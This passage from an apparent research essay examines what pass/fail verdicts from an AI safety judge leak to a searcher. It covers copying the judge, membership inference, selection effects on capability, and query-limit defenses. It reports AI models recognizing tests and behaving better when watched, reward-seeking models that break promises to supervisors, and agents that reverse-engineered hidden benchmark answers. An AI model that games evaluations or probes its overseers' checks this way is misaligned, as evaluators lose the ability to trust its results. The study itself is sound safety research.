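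The figure for random designs depends on the *Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension* of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of items that rules in the class can divide into passes and fails in every possible way. With two features, designs are points on a sheet of paper and a linear rule is a straight line across it. Lines can divide three points in all eight ways if the points are not in a row, but they cannot divide any four points in all sixteen ways, so the VC dimension is 3. For a linear rule with n features it is n + 1, or 21 for the 20 features in the example. The number of random examples needed for an error rate of ε is roughly the VC dimension divided by ε, which gives 21/0.01 = 2,100.

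### Where good questions help less

Well-chosen questions can reduce the number of verdicts needed for a given precision, but a richer class of rules still requires more verdicts. A class with VC dimension d contains at least 2ᵈ different rules, and k verdicts can distinguish at most 2ᵏ, so identifying the rule exactly can take d verdicts or more. Suppose the judge also gave points to every pair of features, to reflect dangers such as combining long-term memory with internet access. A rule over 20 features would then have 210 weights and a VC dimension of 211. The searcher would need about 21,000 random examples, or about 1,400 well-chosen ones if halving still worked as well.

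For some rules, choosing the questions saves no queries. Angluin proves that if a judge passes exactly one of the 2ⁿ designs with n on-or-off features, a searcher may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to identify it, as in the earlier example of trying combinations one by one. The class of such judges has a VC dimension of 1 and is easy to learn approximately. A copy that rejects every design agrees with the judge on all but one, but it is useless for finding the design that passes, so a high rate of agreement does not guarantee a useful copy.

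A single example of the rarer verdict can make the problem much easier. Suppose a judge fails only designs that combine long-term memory, internet access and a lack of human approval. Lowd and Meek point out that someone with one failing example of such a rule can flip each of the example's features in turn. Any flip that turns the fail into a pass identifies part of the forbidden combination. With 20 features, this takes 20 verdicts.

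On-or-off features make even linear rules hard to copy in full. Lowd and Meek prove that working out whether a given feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For example, a feature worth half a point may matter only when the other features add up to exactly the threshold. But a searcher who only wants to build something may not need the whole rule. Lowd and Meek's method starts from any design that passes and gradually changes it to resemble the one the searcher would prefer, checking each change with the judge. If every change counts equally, the result differs from the preferred design in at most twice as many features as necessary.

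### Copying trained models

Real models usually have more complicated rules. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) tried copying the kinds of model that companies such as Amazon offered through online prediction services. Those services returned a precise confidence score with each label, which made copying easy. For a linear model with d features, each score gives one equation, and d + 1 equations are enough to solve for all the weights. Tramèr and colleagues used 650 queries, costing seven cents, to copy one model that they had trained themselves on Amazon's service. The copy matched the original on every input they tried.

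The researchers then tried to copy the models using labels alone. Their best method for linear models trained a rough copy on random queries, then repeatedly queried the original on the inputs where the copy was least certain and retrained the copy. After an average of 827 queries, the copies agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs. Small neural networks took 108,200 queries each, and choosing the queries adaptively gave little benefit over choosing them at random. Overall, hiding the scores increased the number of queries needed by a factor of about 20 to 100 but did not prevent copying.

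Cryptographers have since tried to recover a network's exact weights from its labels. They study ReLU networks, in which each unit, or neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The boundary between two labels is flat except where a neuron switches on or off, and there it usually bends. An attacker can find the boundary by repeatedly halving the gap between two inputs with different labels, follow it to a bend, and use many such bends to calculate the neurons' weights, one layer at a time.

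*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. The attack worked only on networks with up to four neurons and took exponential time, according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024). Carlini and colleagues recovered all 935,370 parameters (the weights and other numbers a model learns in training) of a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories. But this was a proof of concept. They calculated the slope of the boundary from the network's internals instead of measuring it with queries, and they assumed, for each layer they attacked, that they had already recovered the earlier ones perfectly. Their result therefore does not show how many queries a real attacker would need.

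They also argued that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the network, or no faster than some fixed power of it. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that this is not always true. Some neurons in deep networks are almost always on, and the number of queries needed to catch one switching off can grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can sometimes work out such a neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer.

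The same team later used only labels to carry out the whole attack on trained networks, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The networks recognized handwritten digits or items of clothing. The table compares these results with the earlier ones.

| Model | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement with the original |
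|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two labels (Tramèr and colleagues) | about 40 | 827 | 20 | over 99% |
| Linear, more than two labels (Tramèr and colleagues) | about 260 | 26,000 | 100 | over 99.9% |
| Small neural networks (Tramèr and colleagues) | about 1,100 | 108,200 | 100 | 98–99% |
| Four hidden layers (Ito and colleagues) | 13,546 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 | 98.5–100% |
| Six hidden layers (Ito and colleagues) | 14,090 | 106 billion | 7.5 million | 99.7–99.9% |

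Much of the extra effort was probably needed because the goal was more ambitious. Tramèr and colleagues wanted copies that gave the same labels, while Ito and colleagues recovered nearly every neuron's weights to within about one part in 100,000. They measured agreement on random noise, not on pictures of digits or clothes.

Even exact recovery would not reveal the original scores, because doubling every score, for example, changes no label. Similarly, a perfect copy of the judge's verdicts would not reveal the predictor's probabilities unless the searcher could also vary the threshold.

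### Finding out what the judge learned from

Membership inference relies on models behaving differently on their training data than on new data. *OSLO* (2024) describes how an attacker who sees only labels can make small changes to a record and check whether its label stays the same. Labels on training records tend to survive larger changes, so an unusually robust label suggests that the record was in the training data. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), attacks like this worked about as well as attacks that used confidence scores. On non-image data, they came within four percentage points, using 10,000 queries. All the attacks became weaker as the training set grew.

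Large language models are harder targets, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and usually show them each passage only once or a few times. Researchers often measure success by the *AUC*, the probability that an attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random new one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that older label-only methods scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on one open model. The paper's own method, which estimates word probabilities from text that the model generates, scored 0.64, about as well as attacks that used the real probabilities. "Label-only" here means that the attacker gets text, which carries far more information than a single verdict.

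The training passages in that test dated from before 2017 and the new ones from after 2023, so an attack could score well partly by telling old text from new. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) built a test with closely matched passages and tried 18 attacks on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The best attacks averaged 0.68, even with access to output probabilities. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) scaled up one of the strongest known attacks, which trains many other models for comparison. This attack also scored below 0.7 in practical settings.

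Scores like these are weak evidence about any one record. At one setting, He and colleagues' method identified 4.9% of training records while wrongly flagging 1% of records outside the training data. If a searcher had a list of suspected incidents and one in a hundred was in the judge's training data, only about 5% of the incidents flagged at those rates would be real matches.

*Fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, more specialized dataset, leaves much clearer traces. In *Pop Quiz Attack*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six language models on collections of news, fiction, film and medical records. They then asked each model four multiple-choice questions about each record and guessed that the record was in the training data if the model got at least two right. The AUC averaged 0.873, and simple questions worked better than complicated ones.

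A judge would therefore be most exposed if its developers had fine-tuned it on a small collection of incident reports or rejected designs. A searcher who gets only verdicts could not quiz the judge, but could submit variations on a suspected design and see how much has to change before the judge passes it. If many variations still fail, that would be weak evidence that the design was in the collection, because a very dangerous design would also keep failing. The searcher must also already have a design in mind, so the method can only test guesses. Confirming a guess could still be useful, because it would suggest that somebody had built a similar agent or taken the idea seriously.

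### Full and local copies

A searcher is very unlikely to be able to fully copy a predictor like the Scientist AI from verdicts alone. The networks that Ito and colleagues copied have about 14,000 parameters, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Even at the much lower rate of 100 queries per parameter, copying a model with 100 billion parameters would take ten trillion verdicts, or about 300 years at a thousand per second. The exact methods also require adjusting lists of numbers by tiny amounts, which is rarely possible for a design written in text and code. Most of the information in the predictor would also never affect a verdict on the designs that the searcher submits.

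However, a developer with a capable language model could fine-tune it on a transcript of designs and verdicts. The model would already contain most of the relevant knowledge, so it would only have to learn which designs the judge considers safe. This could take far fewer queries than training a copy from scratch, but the copying experiments above give little idea of how many, because none of them started from a capable model.

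A searcher who wants to improve one existing agent might need only a *local* copy, which imitates the judge only for similar designs. Suppose the agent has 20 numerical settings, such as running time and budget, and the searcher plans to change each only slightly. If the boundary between "yes" and "no" verdicts curves gently, it is nearly flat over a small enough range, so a linear rule may fit it well. A few hundred well-chosen queries might then be enough to build the copy. If the searcher switched to a new architecture or moved far from the original settings, the copy would become unreliable and they would have to query the judge again.

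Even a good local copy would make many mistakes among the designs it passes. Suppose the judge passes 2% of nearby designs and the copy agrees with it 99% of the time, with its errors split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails. A quarter of the designs the copy passes would then fail the real judge. The searcher could still try thousands of designs on the copy and submit only the best few to the judge, which would reject any that the copy had wrongly passed. This check would not catch the judge's own false passes. If the copy reproduces them, searching thousands of designs on the copy is more likely to find one than making a few hundred queries to the judge.

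## Does choosing designs that pass safety checks also choose for capability?

A searcher can measure a design's capability without the judge, but safety verdicts may still affect how capable the surviving designs are. Some skills make an agent both more useful and more likely to pass. A capable agent may also notice that it is being tested and behave better, and a pass may persuade a developer to go ahead with a capable design they would otherwise have held back because of doubts. Other designs pass only because they are too weak to do harm, and in that case a fail suggests that a design is more capable.

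### How far selection can shift capability

Suppose the judge gives every design a hidden safety score and passes only the fraction q with the highest scores. The effect on capability depends on q, which is smaller for a stricter judge, and on the *correlation* r between safety and capability. The correlation ranges from −1, when the safest designs are always the least capable, to 1, when they are always the most capable, and is 0 when there is no relationship.

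It is simplest to measure both in *standard deviations*, a unit based on how widely values spread around their average. In a *normal*, or bell-shaped, distribution, about two-thirds of values lie within one standard deviation of the average. If safety and capability are jointly normal, designs with a safety score s standard deviations above average are, on average, r × s standard deviations above average in capability. The average safety score of the designs that pass is called the *selection intensity*, i(q). Therefore

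shift in average capability = r × i(q), with i(q) = φ(z)/q,

where z is the cutoff that a fraction q of designs exceed and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at that point. For the top 10%, z is 1.28 and i(q) is 1.75.

| Share of designs that pass | Selection intensity | Shift if r = 0.5 | Shift if r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | +0.40 | −0.24 |
| 10% | 1.75 | +0.88 | −0.53 |
| 1% | 2.67 | +1.33 | −0.80 |
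| 0.1% | 3.37 | +1.68 | −1.01 |

A gain of 1.33 standard deviations would make the average passing design more capable than about 91% of all designs, while a loss of 0.80 would make it more capable than only about 21%. But choosing safe designs is a poor way to look for capable ones, because a searcher who could measure capability directly and kept the top 1% would gain 2.67 standard deviations, twice as much as from safety verdicts with r = 0.5.

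The correlation matters more to a searcher who wants designs that both pass and are highly capable. Suppose 10% of all designs pass. Among designs two standard deviations above average in capability, about 37% pass if r is 0.5, but only about 2% if r is −0.3. On average, the searcher would have to submit about three of these designs to get one pass if r is 0.5, and about 41 if r is −0.3.

Real collections of designs may be far from normal. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a formula that holds for any distribution and turns out to be the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If selection changes how common each item is but not the items themselves, the change in the average of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and the factor by which each item's share grows or shrinks. For a pass-or-fail test, this comes to

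shift in average capability = (1 − q) × (average capability of passes − average capability of fails).

Neither formula gives the sign of the effect, which depends on the designs and on what the judge measures.

### Skills that help an agent pass

An agent must understand an instruction to follow it and foresee an accident to avoid it. A laboratory agent that doesn't know which chemicals react violently may cause an explosion even if it is trying to avoid one. This need for competence should make r positive.

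*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how closely safety tests track general ability. The researchers scored 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, from grade-school math to medical questions, and combined the results into a single capability score that accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then correlated this score with scores on many safety benchmarks, reversing scales where needed so that higher meant safer. The last column of the table treats each correlation as r and gives the change in capability, in standard deviations, that would result from keeping only the safest 10% of models.

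| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Shift from keeping the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | +1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 | +1.4 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 | +1.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | It shows less stereotyped bias | 0.29 | +0.5 |
| Human jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around its safeguards | −0.31 | −0.6 |
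| MACHIAVELLI | It commits fewer ethical violations in text adventure games | −0.53 | −0.9 |
| Sycophancy | It is less inclined to repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −1.2 |
| WMDP biosecurity | It knows less that would help someone make a biological weapon | −0.88 | −1.5 |

(Ren and colleagues used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. For normal data these differ from r by less than 0.02.)

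Ren and colleagues found that about half of the benchmarks they studied largely measured general ability. Scores on tests of what a model knows about ethics rose with capability, while scores on tests of how it tends to behave often fell. They suggest this distinction but warn against relying on it without measurement. For example, capability had a correlation of 0.66 with resistance to small changes in wording, such as typos and paraphrases, but a negative correlation with resistance to jailbreaks, although the verbal arguments for studying the two are similar.

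A judge of agent designs would have to consider both knowledge and behavior, so these results don't show whether its verdicts would correlate positively or negatively with capability. The strongest models in the study, such as Llama-3 70B, are far weaker than those of late 2026, and the correlations may have changed since.

### When safety training costs ability

More recent experiments compare the same model before and after safety training, and many find that the training reduces capability. *Safety Tax* (2025) examines reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Training a model to reason had made it more likely to produce harmful answers, so the researchers trained it further on examples of safe behavior. Training on plain refusals cut reasoning accuracy by about 15 percentage points in each of two models. Training on a dataset called SafeChain reduced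 accuracy less but was also less effective at restoring safety.

Better training can avoid much of this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own output. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the originals, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for one dataset and 21.2% for another. The loss tended to be larger when the examples differed more from what the model would have written. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that earlier remedies reduced the loss but left a slight one. *SAVeR²* (2026) formally defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the original model, so it can be zero under this definition.

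Making a model safer can reduce its reasoning ability even if safety and reasoning are positively correlated across models. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 for reasoning and 40, 60 and 80 for safety. Safety training then raises each model's safety score by 15 points and lowers its reasoning score by 10. The correlation across all six versions is still about 0.75, because the better reasoners were also much safer before the training.

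The sign of r therefore depends on which designs the searcher submits. More capable designs may pass more often when the searcher varies the size of the model, but less often when the searcher varies the amount of safety training on one model. Developers often work on a single agent, which is closer to the second case.

### Agents that recognize a test

Capability can also help a design pass without making it safer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading the internal activity of each of six models could distinguish test prompts from prompts typical of real use with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. Larger models seem better at recognizing tests, according to the summary of recent work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That summary also describes an outside evaluator who declined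 to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a milder version of the same concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

If misaligned agents behave well whenever they notice a test, the more capable ones will tend to pass. Suppose weak and strong misaligned designs are equally common, but 10% of the weak ones and 60% of the strong ones pass. Six out of every seven misaligned designs that pass would then be strong.

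However, a model that notices a test may not act on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are in a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model might even behave worse if it realizes that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences, which would make some capable designs fail the safety checks.

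Test recognition matters most when the judge runs the agent. If a predictor reads only the architecture and training recipe, the agent has no test to recognize. But if the submission includes records of the agent's behavior in earlier tests, and the predictor relies on them, test recognition matters again because the agent may have recognized those tests.

### What training spreads along with good scores

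Selection can also spread traits that nobody was selecting for. Soubki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a hint from the user in each prompt. They rewarded correct answers, not agreement with the hint. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. Following hints had coincided with correct answers during training, so the reward made both more common.

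Selection can spread a trait only if it is already present. Under a rule in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of training increases a behavior's log-weight in proportion to both the share of attempts that show it and how far above average those attempts score. A behavior in 20% of attempts therefore starts out growing ten times as fast as an equally rewarded one in 2%. The developers fitted the rule's one constant to a single run and compared the rule's predictions with the gains in 318 runs.

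One trait that could spread this way is *reward-seeking*, which means working out what the grader wants and doing it. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes this from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model might see that it could cheat on a programming test, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write honest code instead. This model is seeking reward but not hacking, and its code looks just like that of a model that never considered cheating.

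Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell such models apart. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They then trained two copies of each version on two sets of invented documents, one for each copy. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave the copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

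| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also increasingly favored the grader over users or developers during training, though the strength of the trend varied. The late version's honesty seems to have depended heavily on its estimate of what the grader would reward. An ordinary honesty test whose grader rewarded honesty might not have revealed this.

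The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it with Olmo 3 and did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a possible reason why some training runs would encourage reward-seeking more than others. Its mathematical framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work on every kind of task. Suppose a run consists of 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that suits this task and a general habit of guessing what the grader will reward can both earn rewards on all 10,000. If the run instead covers 100 kinds of task equally, each specialized trick can earn rewards on only 100 attempts, while the general habit can still earn them on all 10,000.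 *Physics of RL*, which uses a simpler toy model, reaches the similar conclusion that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out very rare.

A search that rewards agents for passing many different safety tests may favor agents that are good at predicting what graders will approve, which is itself a skill. Højmark and colleagues expect that a competent reward-seeker could score as well as a model that shares its developers' intentions, so adding more tests of the same kind would not necessarily remove reward-seekers.

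### Permission to build a stronger agent

Safety verdicts can lead people to build more capable agents even if r is zero. Suppose a developer has 100 designs with normally distributed capabilities but is unsure which are safe. Without a judge, it is willing to build only from the ten weakest, and the most capable of those is about 1.3 standard deviations below average. If a judge passes ten designs at random with respect to capability, the most capable of them is about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The developer can then build an agent about 2.8 standard deviations more capable than it would have built without the judge.

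The selection formula doesn't capture this effect because it compares passing designs with all designs, while the developer compares them with what it would have built without the judge. Without the judge, a bolder developer would have built the strongest of the 100 designs, at about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If it respects the verdicts, it ends up with a weaker agent than that.

Companies do make decisions in this order. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on the review a model goes through before staff use it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were by then making heavy use of an unreleased model, more capable than any the company had released, to write software and generate training data. It is unclear whether a less favorable review would have stopped them. Permission probably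 has the largest effect on cautious developers who already have strong designs they aren't using, and these developers are also the most likely to consult a judge.

### Passing because of weakness

A pass is often as much evidence of an agent's capabilities as of its goals. Anthropic argued in its August report that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. The first of its eight supporting claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without getting caught.

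METR's review of this argument relies even more heavily on the models' limited capabilities. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because of those limits and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. A year earlier, in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), limited capabilities had also been part of the case for accepting a low risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

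A pass on these grounds may not apply to the next, stronger model. One limitation Anthropic lists for its argument is that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

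If designs often pass because they are weak, a reckless searcher who wants a strong agent can keep the designs that fail. Suppose half of the submitted designs are strong, and the judge fails 50% of the strong ones but only 5% of the weak ones. A design that fails then has a 91% chance of being strong, while one that passes has only about a 34% chance. Selecting designs this way would be especially useful before training, when the alternative is spending millions of dollars to find out how well each design works.

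A searcher can learn about capability from fails even when passes provide almost no information. If r is −0.3 and only 1% of designs fail, the mean capability of those that fail is 0.80 standard deviations above that of the whole collection, while the mean for those that pass is less than 0.01 below it. However, a judge may also fail a design because it is confusing or unlike anything in the data, which would make a fail a less reliable sign of high capability.

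The weakest design is an *inert* one, such as a program that stops as soon as it starts. Building it leaves the log-odds of harm essentially unchanged, so it would pass at any positive threshold under the rule in LawZero's 2026 paper, adapted to agents. The judge needs no information about the program's intentions, if it has any.

Designs that do nothing can reverse the apparent relationship between safety and capability. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 designs do nothing, and that all 900 pass the safety checks and score 0 for capability. The other 100 work and average 50, and the 20 of these that pass average 60. Among working designs, those that pass are more capable than those that fail, which average 47.5. Across all 1,000 designs, however, those that pass average only about 1.3, far below the 47.5 for those that fail.

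| Group | Average capability of all designs | Average capability of designs that pass |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 designs | 5 | 1.3 |
| The 100 that work | 50 | 60 |

In the whole collection, designs that pass the safety check tend to be less capable than those that fail, but among the designs that work, those that pass tend to be more capable. All 80 designs that fail do work, so an amateur who could not tell a working design from a useless one would learn more from a fail than from a pass. An experienced developer would discard the 900 useless designs before consulting the judge, and so would see only the positive relationship between passing and capability.

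### Asking about intentions and strength separately

An operator might avoid these effects by asking whether a design would cause harm if it could, instead of asking about its overall risk. That risk is roughly the chance that the agent could cause the harm multiplied by the chance that it would if it could. Suppose one design has a 0.1% chance of being able to cause a disaster and an 80% chance of causing it if able, while another has an 80% chance of being able and a 0.1% chance of causing it if able. Both have a risk of 0.08%, so both pass at a threshold of 1%. If the operator asks only whether each design would cause the disaster if able, the first fails and the second passes.

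Researchers have separated ability from *calibration*, or whether a model is right as often as it expects to be, in a similar way. The *Brier score* grades predictions by the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 0 being perfect. Ren and colleagues found that it closely tracked accuracy across language models, with a correlation of 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20 with accuracy. The Brier score tracks accuracy because it adds a term for calibration to one that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. For example, a model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time scores 0.21, and one that is 99% confident and right 99% of the time scores about 0.01, although both are perfectly calibrated.

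The Scientist AI is supposed to estimate the probability of one statement given another, so the conditional question fits its format. But for a weak agent, the question may not have a clear answer. Giving the agent new tools might not change its goals, whereas training it to be much more capable could, and the stronger agent would be a different design. An operator would have to specify how the imagined agent became able to cause the harm. For a program that does nothing, the condition may make no sense, so it is simpler to require every design to complete some useful tasks before the judge considers it.

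An agent can also behave well for the wrong reason, such as expecting its grader to reward it. To test for this, an operator could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues and ask what the agent would do if it believed that its grader rewarded the opposite behavior. They found that some models recognize such a conflict as a test when it appears in the prompt. One model decided to side with the users because it thought graders would reward that choice. Changing the model's beliefs through training is meant to avoid this problem, but it requires access to the weights. Without that access, a predictor would have to estimate the result from the information it has about the design.

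More precise questions can also reveal more to the searcher. If the operator returned separate verdicts on whether an agent could cause harm and whether it would if it could, the searcher would know which designs failed because they were capable of harm. Returning only the second verdict would hide this. But weak designs with bad intentions would then fail instead of passing, so the designs that passed would be more capable on average, and each pass would be more useful to someone trying to build a powerful agent.

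## Can limits on querying keep the leakage small?

Operators can limit how many designs a searcher submits, when the searcher sees the verdicts, and which questions the judge will answer. These limits might stop a searcher from learning which designs work, or from finding designs that pass only because the judge makes a mistake. Most of the research is about these mistakes and comes from the study of tests that many people reuse. No limit affects trials on a copy of the judge, because those never reach the operator.

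### Query budgets

A *query budget* is a cap on the number of verdicts a searcher can receive. Since k verdicts multiply the chance of success by at most 2ᵏ, an operator can work backward from the largest chance it is willing to accept. If that chance is t, and the searcher would succeed with probability p without any verdicts, the operator can allow

k = log₂(t/p)

verdicts, rounded down. If p is one in a billion and t is one in ten thousand, k is 16. If p is one in a million, k is only 6.

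Nobody knows p, so the operator has to guess it. The formula also gives the smallest budgets to the developers closest to building a powerful agent, whose designs most need checking. A developer whose p is already above t would get no verdicts.

A cap on fails can allow many more verdicts. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes SparseValidate, a procedure that answers yes-or-no questions about a hidden test. It stops after a set number of answers, or after giving the rarer answer a set number of times. The paper's proof also limits the chance that a search finds a design that passes wrongly because of bad luck in the choice of test cases. If that probability is at most β for any design fixed in advance, then for a design chosen after seeing verdicts it is at most β times the number of possible sequences of verdicts. With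 1,000 verdicts and at most three fails, there are about 167 million such sequences, so a β of one in a trillion would grow to at most about one in 6,000. But a researcher whose first three designs failed would have to stop.

Many operators limit the rate of queries instead of the total. This slows a search but doesn't cap it, since five verdicts a day add up to 1,825 a year.

Leakage also depends on how much detail each answer gives. During the development of *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's collection of day-long tasks for AI agents, the judge for a fluid-dynamics task returned the size of the error on each hidden case. One agent used these errors as equations to work out the hidden answers over more than 400 submissions. It then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table, while the best submission that used a physical model scored 0.165. In a game, another agent deliberately made its results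 more variable and submitted 311 times. Its best score was 1,501, although its average was 484. The developers responded with submission budgets, waiting periods and less detailed feedback.

Even when feedback is less detailed, the number of queries still needs a limit. *AuditLock* (2026) simulates an attacker who gets one summary number about 400 hidden rows of data from each query. On average, the attacker recovered 64% of the hidden values after 40 queries and 84% after 200. With 400 queries, the attacker recovered all of them in every trial.

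### Several accounts

Suppose ten people each have a budget of five verdicts. If they work separately, each can multiply their chance of success by at most 32, so the chance that at least one of them succeeds is at most 320 times p. If they share their results and choose their questions together, they have 50 verdicts, and their chance of success is at most 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times p. The same bound applies to one person with ten accounts.

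The operator therefore needs one budget shared by everyone who might be cooperating. That is hard to enforce if people can open accounts under false names, publish their transcripts, or take the same design to a judge at another company. Competition hosts face a similar problem. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) notes that they limit daily submissions and disqualify people who secretly open extra accounts.

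### Batches fixed in advance

An operator could also withhold all verdicts until the searcher has submitted every design. The searcher then couldn't use each verdict to choose the next design, and so couldn't repeatedly halve the range in which a risk estimate might lie. Ten queries chosen one at a time can narrow that range to about a thousandth of its original width, but ten thresholds fixed in advance only divide it into eleven parts.

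The protection weakens quickly if the operator accepts more than one batch. Three batches of ten can divide the range into 11³ = 1,331 parts, so the operator has to limit the number of batches as well as the number of designs. Even a single batch is enough for the search when the choices in a design affect risk separately.

A searcher who submits a batch can also use the verdicts to build something that was not in it. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how much damage this can do to a test. Its *boosting attack* targets a competition in which people predict hidden yes-or-no labels. Suppose the labels are coin flips, so nobody can really do better than 50%. The attacker submits many random lists of guesses, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The kept lists are right slightly more often than chance on the hidden labels, and the vote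 combines these small advantages.

With 4,000 labels and 1,000 random lists, the combined list would score about 61% on those labels but only 50% on new ones. The attack needs just one bit about each list, and the attacker can write all 1,000 lists before seeing any results. For a fixed batch to offer protection, the operator must therefore also require the final design to come from that batch. Otherwise, k verdicts can again multiply the chance of success by up to 2ᵏ instead of k.

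### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to keep a competition's scores accurate under this kind of attack. It stores each contestant's best score so far. If a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder reports the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it repeats the stored score.

This works because scores can improve only a limited number of times. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a contestant can see at most about 20 improvements, even after 10,000 submissions. By Blum and Hardt's count, the whole transcript carries at most about 430 bits, compared with 10,000 if the host answered a balanced yes-or-no question about every submission.

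Blum and Hardt ran the boosting attack against a version of the Ladder that sets its margin automatically, using 4,000 labels. The reported score stayed within the range expected from luck alone, whereas ordinary scoring gave a strongly inflated result. Honest contestants lost little, since the rankings barely changed when they rescored 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle.

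Another weakness of the Ladder is that a contestant who opens a new account for each submission gets a fresh score every time. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each place in the ranking instead of one for each team, so the method doesn't have to assume that nobody has two accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) presents a more aggressive attack that adds one feature at a time and tracks which one caused each reported improvement. In a test on data with no real pattern, all ten features that the attack selected matched the hidden answers by chance. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, the Ladder's guarantee also requires about a million test cases for an error of 0.01.

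Under a similar rule, a safety judge would report a design only if it were clearly safer than the searcher's previous best. This would hide small differences between designs, but it would also prevent an honest developer from learning that a change had made an agent slightly more dangerous.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues take a different approach, which relies on differential privacy. An algorithm is *differentially private* if changing one record in its data barely changes the probability of any result. Formally, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible outputs,

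P(A(S) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(A(S′) is in O) + δ,

where A is the algorithm and ε and δ are small numbers. If ε is 0.1 and δ is 0, changing one record can raise the probability of an output by at most about 11%.

Computer scientists developed this idea to protect people whose records are in a database, but it also protects a test. A searcher can fit a design too closely to a test only if the answers depend noticeably on the particular cases in it. No further calculation on the answers can undo the protection. It weakens with each new answer, though, because the values of ε add up. Ten answers with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1.

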